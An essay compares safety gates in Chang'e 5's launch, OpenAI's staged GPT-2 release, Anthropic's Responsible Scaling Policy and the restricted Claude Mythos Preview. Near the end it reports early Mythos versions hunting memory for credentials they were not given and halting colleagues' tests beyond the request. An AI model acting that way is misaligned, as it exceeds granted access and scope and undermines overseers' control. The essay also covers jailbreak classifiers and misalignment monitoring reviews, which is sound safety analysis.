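Everything that Chang'e 5 had to try for the first time worked well enough to complete the mission. Sampling, which the programme had never attempted in space, fell a little short of its target of about 2 kg. The drill could reach a depth of 2 metres but brought up a core from about 1 metre.

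The Chang'e 5 flight is weak evidence that a technique needs its own test mission, because engineers prepared for lift-off from the Moon and docking without one, and both succeeded. Nor can we tell from the successful return whether the capsule would have survived without the 2014 test. The rocket failure is more informative, because it led the programme to stop.

### A gate that closed

The hold on Chang'e 5 is the programme's clearest documented case of a gate delaying a mission. The gate had all four parts. The condition was a successful flight of the third Long March 5, and the flight itself would provide the evidence. SASTIND announced the rule and presumably had the final say. If the flight failed, Chang'e 5 would have to wait. Unlike with Chang'e 7, the public knew the condition, 20 months before the rocket met it, and knew which rocket component had failed.

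This was a readiness gate, and it stopped a launch that people badly wanted. When the second rocket failed, Chang'e 5 was less than five months from its planned launch. The rocket for Chang'e 5 was due to leave the factory that August, according to Space.com's *China's Most Powerful Rocket to Return to Flight in November*. This schedule suggests that the mission was close to ready, although it is only indirect evidence about the state of the probe.

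The pressure had increased by 2019 because China's first independent Mars mission, Tianwen-1, also needed the Long March 5. If Tianwen-1 missed its launch window in mid-2020, it would have to wait until 2022. The engineers still let the July 2019 date pass and went on changing the engine.

There was good reason to delay Chang'e 5, because the fault lay in a component that every Long March 5 shared. The backup probe, Chang'e 6, would not have helped because it needed the same rocket. The only way to protect either probe was to repair the engine and fly the rocket with a different payload first.

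Shijian-20 was an advanced satellite of nearly 8 tonnes, and its loss would have mattered. But China had already replaced one such satellite, while losing Chang'e 5 would have set back the whole sample-return phase. Planners had in effect made the same choice before the failure, when they put Shijian-18 on the second rocket instead of Chang'e 5, which would have fallen into the sea if it had been on that flight.

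The test was lenient, since a rocket that fails three times in ten will still pass a single-flight test 70% of the time. By the time Chang'e 5 launched, the Long March 5 family had flown successfully three times since the repair, but a rocket with that failure rate would still have about a one in three chance of three successes in a row. The flights were convincing mainly because engineers had found the part that broke, explained why it broke and replaced it. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in a model often can't identify an equivalent part.

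The Chinese planners could also hardly ignore the rocket's failure, because everyone could see it and they had no other rocket to use. A company that holds back a finished AI model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, has to act on test results that are open to interpretation, even though it could still release the model.

The gate protected Chang'e 5, but China lost a satellite in the launch that revealed the fault, and it suspended all its space launches for nearly three months. The Long March 5B, a version of the rocket with the same engines, was to carry the modules of China's space station. An official of the human spaceflight programme confirmed to reporters that the failure would postpone the 5B's first flight, according to SpaceNews. The station's core module, once planned for 2018, had to wait for that flight.

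The wait for a repaired Long March 5 accounts for only about 25 months of Chang'e 5's three-year delay, from November 2017 to December 2019. Scheduling accounts for the other 11 months. The Long March 5B first flew on 5 May 2020 (Shenzhen Daily, *China launches Long March-5B carrier rocket*, 2020). The fourth Long March 5, which SASTIND had promised to Chang'e 5, then carried Tianwen-1 instead. *General Scheme and Key Technology of Long March 5 Launch Vehicle* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) dates that launch to 23 July. Chang'e 5 could wait because it had regular chances to launch, whereas a chance to fly to Mars comes only once every 26 months. Chang'e 4 had also launched before Chang'e 5, in December 2018, although the original plan was for Chang'e 5 to fly about a year earlier. The planners changed the order of the missions, but they did not put any of them on a Long March 5 until the repaired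 engine had flown.

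## GPT-2 in 2019: one language model released in four sizes

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest. It was an early staged release by an AI company, and OpenAI described it as an experiment. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reports that no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

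OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, though getting coherent text often took a few tries. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), and the smallest had 8% as many.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
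| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It did not announce the release schedule in advance. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began to use the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model.

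### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, traces how the concern grew inside the company. Staff experimented with the model during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some people urged a senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. A month or two after the elections, Cameron generated fake news about Brexit and was startled by how good it was.

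The staff also wanted to change how the field published its work before models became more dangerous, so OpenAI could count the experiment as useful even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Cameron expected the attempt to look "like a big joke" in 2019 but thought it would be very important within five years. Time seemed short, because Google researchers had just described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related method.

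### What it learned between stages

Before releasing the second model, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how people were using the first one, and how soon others might publish an equivalent. It also shared the larger, unreleased models with selected outside researchers, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether the text was still detectable after someone retrained the model on a particular subject.

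In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. When Cornell later asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Middlebury researchers showed that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

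Machine-written text was difficult to detect. In its August update, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. To see why that is too low, suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It will correctly flag 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 that people wrote, so people will have written more than four in five of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

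By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although it had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. The lack of strong evidence is only weakly reassuring, because anyone could download the smaller models and run them privately, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Could a stage have failed?

OpenAI came closest to stating a stopping condition in August. It planned to release the full model in a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, "could change this". Although the release had evidence and a decision-maker, OpenAI didn't specify which findings or how much misuse would change the plan, or commit to changing it. The planners of Chang'e 5, by contrast, had named one rocket flight that had to succeed.

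In November, the detector fell well short of the accuracy that OpenAI had thought necessary in August, and Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt the model. If OpenAI had made the release conditional on either result, it would have had to withhold the model.

OpenAI released the full model partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the model already available. That was a fair argument for this step, but a developer who compares each model only with the last one released could justify a long series of small steps that add up to a large one. The company also said it was completing the plan to give others a test case of a full staged release, which was a reason to finish almost regardless of the results. OpenAI might still have stopped if something alarming had happened, but in practice the stages mainly provided time to observe.

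The partnerships were a stronger part of the design because they let outsiders test the full model before its release instead of guessing its behaviour from a smaller one. But OpenAI chose the partners and had to approve their research. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it for reporting unflattering results. The board would make the evidence more independent, but the developer could still decide what to do with it.

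### Hype, or a reasonable precaution?

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building AI models, was among those who dismissed OpenAI's decision as a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued against it more fully in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He pointed out that OpenAI's showcase story called its animals unicorns but described them as having four horns. He thought that no sample was good enough for direct misuse. Zhang had at first linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and in a correction he conceded that the real ones were much closer in quality to the showcase.

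Zhang's broader argument did not depend on the quality of the text. He compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which he thought did little damage because everyone knows that people can fake photographs. He suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it wanted a short delay. A fixed date would have reassured researchers, but it would also have removed the small chance that a bad result would stop the release. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient, questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

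Other critics worried more about the harm to research. Anima Anandkumar of the AI chipmaker Nvidia said that withholding the model hurt students and academics with few resources and did little to stop malicious users from copying it. Rowan Zellers led the team behind Grover, a similar model built to generate fake news for researchers to study. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers could not develop defences without them. Apart from OpenAI's few partners, researchers had to wait as long as the public.

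Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were being cautious because they were not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark, the policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Setting a precedent is a good reason to try a staged release on a fairly weak model, but it doesn't answer Zellers's complaint about access.

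Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, could not decide who was right. He favoured giving people time to prepare, as computer-security researchers do when they warn those affected by a flaw before publishing its details. But he also expected the worst misuse to come from governments that could easily afford to build their own version, while many people who might defend against that misuse could not.

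### Students build their own

Howard guessed that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. OpenAI had described its method and published some of the code, so the main obstacle was computing power. Google gave several teams free use of its chips. One student who used them told Shevlane that Google wanted to show how well the chips could train large models.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and planned to release it. OpenAI staff called him but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of future AI, persuaded him to keep it private, arguing that GPT-2 would do little harm but that developers of more dangerous systems would need to feel free to take their time. Leahy's model had in any case turned out to be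 significantly worse than GPT-2, as he acknowledged in *Addendum*.

Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing at about $50,000 and emphasised that neither student had worked on language models before. On standard tests of word prediction, the copy was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million version. Gokaslan and Cohen also published a recreation of OpenAI's training data, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

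From then on, OpenAI gained little safety by waiting. It held back the full model for another 75 days. In that time, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, and Zellers's team released the largest version of Grover. Cameron admitted that the spread of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its own.

The earlier months of waiting achieved more. Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" because malicious users had to wait about four to seven months to download a comparable model. The wait was that long partly because other developers cooperated. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back their larger models in deference to OpenAI, and Nvidia did not release the weights of a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

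But any capable team could end the delay by declining to cooperate, as the Brown students did. An AI developer's wait protects the public only while everyone else who can build a similar model also holds back, whereas China's wait for a repaired rocket protected Chang'e 5 whatever other countries did. A leak can also end the wait. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

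### Learning from successive deployments

OpenAI let developers use GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through a platform without giving them the model's weights, so the company kept control of the model and could monitor how people used it. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about keeping weights private, but added that not all his colleagues agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025).

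Controlled access makes it easier to learn from one release before making the next. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, made this argument in April 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2023). He said developers will fail to predict some of a model's problems, so the technology should have "early and frequent contact with reality" while they are still improving it. He suggested releasing successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through a single training run. Users would receive a series of slightly better models instead of an occasional big upgrade.

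Each GPT-2 model released was two to three times the size of the one before. Checkpoints could be much closer together, which should make experience with one a better guide to the next. The developer could correct a fault that appeared before the model became much more capable, and the public would have time to adapt.

Staged release works best for faults that are common, visible and repairable. If 300 people try a model and none misuses it, that result is still statistically compatible with a misuse rate of about 1%, or 10,000 people in every million. The rate among the public could be even higher if the developer chose the 300 because it trusted them. For a danger such as help with a biological weapon, even one case might be too many, so a developer can't wait to learn from it. Developers also need a way to decide when to stop, so Brockman's series of checkpoints would still need a gate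 between releases.

OpenAI still favours wide access. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued that AI at roughly its 2025 level should "diffuse everywhere", but that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. In 2026, OpenAI's releases also depend on capability thresholds and on internal tests like those that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

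## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: safeguards tied to capability

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it never specified a result that would stop the next stage. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework meant to set such conditions in advance. Under the policy, a model's abilities determine which safeguards it needs. The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It no longer contains the original's best-known promise, to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

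### From a named danger to a safeguard

The policy starts from a specific way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic sets a capability threshold for that danger, tests its models against it, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that reaches it. A model reaches the first weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

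Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model through Anthropic's services, and security safeguards protect its weights from theft. Until 2026 the policy grouped both kinds into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, under which Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as sophisticated thieves without state backing.

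Most of the tests are "rule-out" evaluations. If a model fails a task that any dangerous model could do, Anthropic can conclude that it is below the threshold. A "rule-in" evaluation is meant to prove that a model has crossed the threshold, and is harder to run because it usually involves human volunteers. Where possible, the testers use a copy of the model without its usual refusals, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

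The 2023 policy specified many details of the testing, and Anthropic did not follow all of them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that it finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 it replaced the prescribed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

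The new rule put the burden of proof on the developer. A model had to have the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that it was well below a threshold. GPT-2's release had the opposite default. But the new rule also left more to the judgement of Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, in May 2025. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed far enough below the weapons threshold but had improved on some related tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to prepare the new safeguards for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them.

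These are some of the biology tests that Anthropic reported in the system card, the document of test results published with the model:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score of people without the model, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
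| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 questions (52%) |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average score of 22.1% | Above the line, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet already was |
| Four sets of questions about laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group could use only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. On average, people without Claude scored 25%, those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those using Opus 4 scored 63%. All of them made critical errors.

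Opus 4 technically passed this trial, with a ratio of 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small, because the ratio would have been almost 2.9 if the people without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%. The upper threshold of 5 times was less useful because no model could have reached it. Even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the 25% average. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

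The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in threshold on one of the two virology tasks. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned it for three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, and some outside testers thought it behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tried. But it made errors that would have stopped many attackers, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, and said it might remove the extra safeguards if further tests cleared Opus 4.

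### What Anthropic switched on

The main new deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions. Someone building a weapon would need help with many steps over a long time, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use. For the same reason, the classifiers do not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up.

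Anthropic also began searching past conversations for jailbreaks and offered rewards to outsiders who found them. It expected to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before relying on them for Opus 4. The Chang'e engineers did something similar when they put new equipment on a type of satellite that had already worked at the Moon. The lunar method fits AI best in testing safeguards, because Anthropic can try one on an older model before a more dangerous model depends on it.

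Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and computers would run only approved software. A less common control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

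Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that dangerous users were more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but a security requirement is harder to trust when the company that must meet it changes it shortly before a release.

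The classifiers also had to keep working for as long as the model was available, whereas a rocket has to work for only minutes after it passes its readiness review. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that summer that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, and it raised its assessment of the past risk as a result.

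### Novices in a real laboratory

Anthropic's planning trial measured how well people wrote plans, and a good plan is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic called such trials much weaker proxies for the real world and said it was unsure how its measurements would translate. It therefore could not fully answer the question in the title of Ho and Berg's (2025) article, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

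*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks were chosen to resemble stages in producing a virus, and included growing cells. The researchers randomly assigned each novice to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet, then compared how many in each group completed a core set of tasks.

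Only four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (nearly 7%) finished the set of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, with the widest gap in cell culture, at 69% to 55%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

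The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists over a summer, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because with only nine people finishing, it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The results also don't show how much a model helps trained biologists, or how much a late-2026 model helps anyone.

The result is consistent with Anthropic's, since a model may improve a novice's written plan far more than the novice's lab work. But it suggests that a planning trial can overstate the practical danger. If Anthropic made that mistake with Opus 4, it added some unnecessary safeguards and wrongly blocked some questions, which is much better than understating the danger.

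A bigger problem for a release gate is that this research is slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about half a year after the last novice left the laboratory. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Chang'e 5-T1 capsule returned three years before the planned launch of the mission that needed the test, but by the time an equally careful test of an AI model produces results, the developer may have already replaced the model.

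### The promise to pause

In the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Through version 2.2, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

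Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, dropped the general commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. The commitments to delay now depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Through version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate for a dangerous model | No training or deployment until they are adequate | No general commitment, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |
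| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | The same rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | The same rule | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy clarified that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic would have had that option anyway, and the clarification does not commit it to anything.

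The policy counts a model as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, which narrows the commitments further. A model could cross the policy's higher biological threshold, for novel weapons, without triggering any promised delay. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and advise governments on the most worrying threats. It now recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could stop very well-resourced attackers, but says it can't commit to adopting them on its own.

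A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If progress in a normal year were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold increase. Version 3.4 added that the second condition is not met if AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Both commitments to delay depend on this threshold, though Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

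Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because one company's pause may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The staged release of GPT-2 had the same problem when two students published a copy.

The argument has force, but it applies to any safeguard that slows a developer down, and Anthropic gave up the commitment while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He thought it more honest to say so openly than to break the commitments quietly later. The new commitments may never take effect, since Anthropic decides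 whether their conditions apply and expects it will often lack the information to tell.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make most of the decisions. If they justify going ahead largely by comparing Anthropic's risks with its competitors', they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The Trust can also demand an outside review of Anthropic's reasoning.

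OpenAI and Google also keep these decisions inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses early-warning tests to show when a model is approaching a "critical capability level". The company then draws up a response, and an internal governance body must accept a written safety case before general release. Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its caution depend on rivals, since its framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

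### Judging the models of 2026

Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached the lower biological threshold, which covers weapons that already exist. It did so for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's system card, and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It is harder to judge whether a model has reached the higher threshold, which the policy has defined since May 2026 as being able to replace a leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. There are perhaps only hundreds of such specialists in the world.

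A model can be very helpful without meeting this definition. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model was still below the higher threshold. It admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In November 2026 it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

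Anthropic has begun to match safeguards to users as well as to models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms, with extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity for Fable, the version for general use. Earlier that year, the company went further and offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users.

Since February 2026 the policy has also required a risk report every three to six months, covering publicly available models and some that only Anthropic's staff use. During Anthropic's own tests that year, Claude models got into outside systems. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably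 prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. It rates the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all METR staff, examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

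This agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds, because arguments that rely on a model's limited ability get weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic keeps building more capable models. Under the policy, developers are expected to rely on such arguments at first and to need better evidence about monitoring and behaviour later. METR's review suggests that by mid-2026 Anthropic did not yet have enough of that evidence.

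Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to redact their text or veto its publication, but did neither. Its comments on the draft led to clarifications and small changes in wording but did not alter any conclusion.

By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had agreed to a closer arrangement with METR. From 15 October, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors and could not veto the risk analysis they published, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR (2026) had already found in May that the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report was not adequately supported, and it expected the company to revise the public text.

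METR's next assessments, in November, concerned the same danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed "their early warning threshold". Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic allowed the main conclusions about risk to appear, but said the redacted evidence could help other developers move faster.

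## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access after a jump in capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then, and said it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic states in the system card that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. The company was mainly worried about the model's ability to break into software, so it gave access to organisations that could use the same ability to repair software.

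Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Claude Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 to start out with no public release. In 2019 OpenAI had worried about what people might do with fake text, while Anthropic could name specific flaws that its model had already found and, in some cases, exploited.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme of the same name with eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All had to use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough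 Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

Anthropic's ordinary customers had access only to weaker models. Anthropic assessed that Claude Opus 4.8, which these customers received in late May, still did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities.

Anthropic gave the model to its own staff first. Before allowing wide internal use, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

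The review missed many problems. Early versions were later found searching computer memory for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. When a researcher asked one of them to stop a single test, it shut down all similar tests that colleagues were running. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests could not easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers where these problems arose.

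### The case for a head start

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

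Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at building exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this task into a test of whether a model could break into part of the browser with some of its usual defences removed. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, though almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws. Outside testers judged that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself. It found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs).

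The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that the model is better than others at finding vulnerabilities. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found a major advance in that skill. Both could be right, because finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are separate skills. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

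The argument for giving defenders early access is that existing software contains undiscovered flaws, and attackers would have the easier job if both sides got a much better tool on the same day. Attackers need only one exploit, while defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a patch to fix it, and persuade users to install the patch. A head start lets defenders do some of this work first. It lasts only until someone else releases a similar model, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months.

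Whereas OpenAI's partners had studied GPT-2 before its full release, Anthropic's partners were supposed to make the model less dangerous to release by repairing its likely targets. Defenders need to make the same requests as attackers, so Anthropic monitored its partners' requests without blocking any. The arrangement therefore could not test the safeguards needed for a public release. Anthropic planned to introduce the blocking safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk, much as it had done with its biology classifiers.

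### How far above the trend?

To measure the jump, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A simple average would not work because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. In the method's basic form, a model of ability *A* gets an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. If *A* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of *A*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known results.

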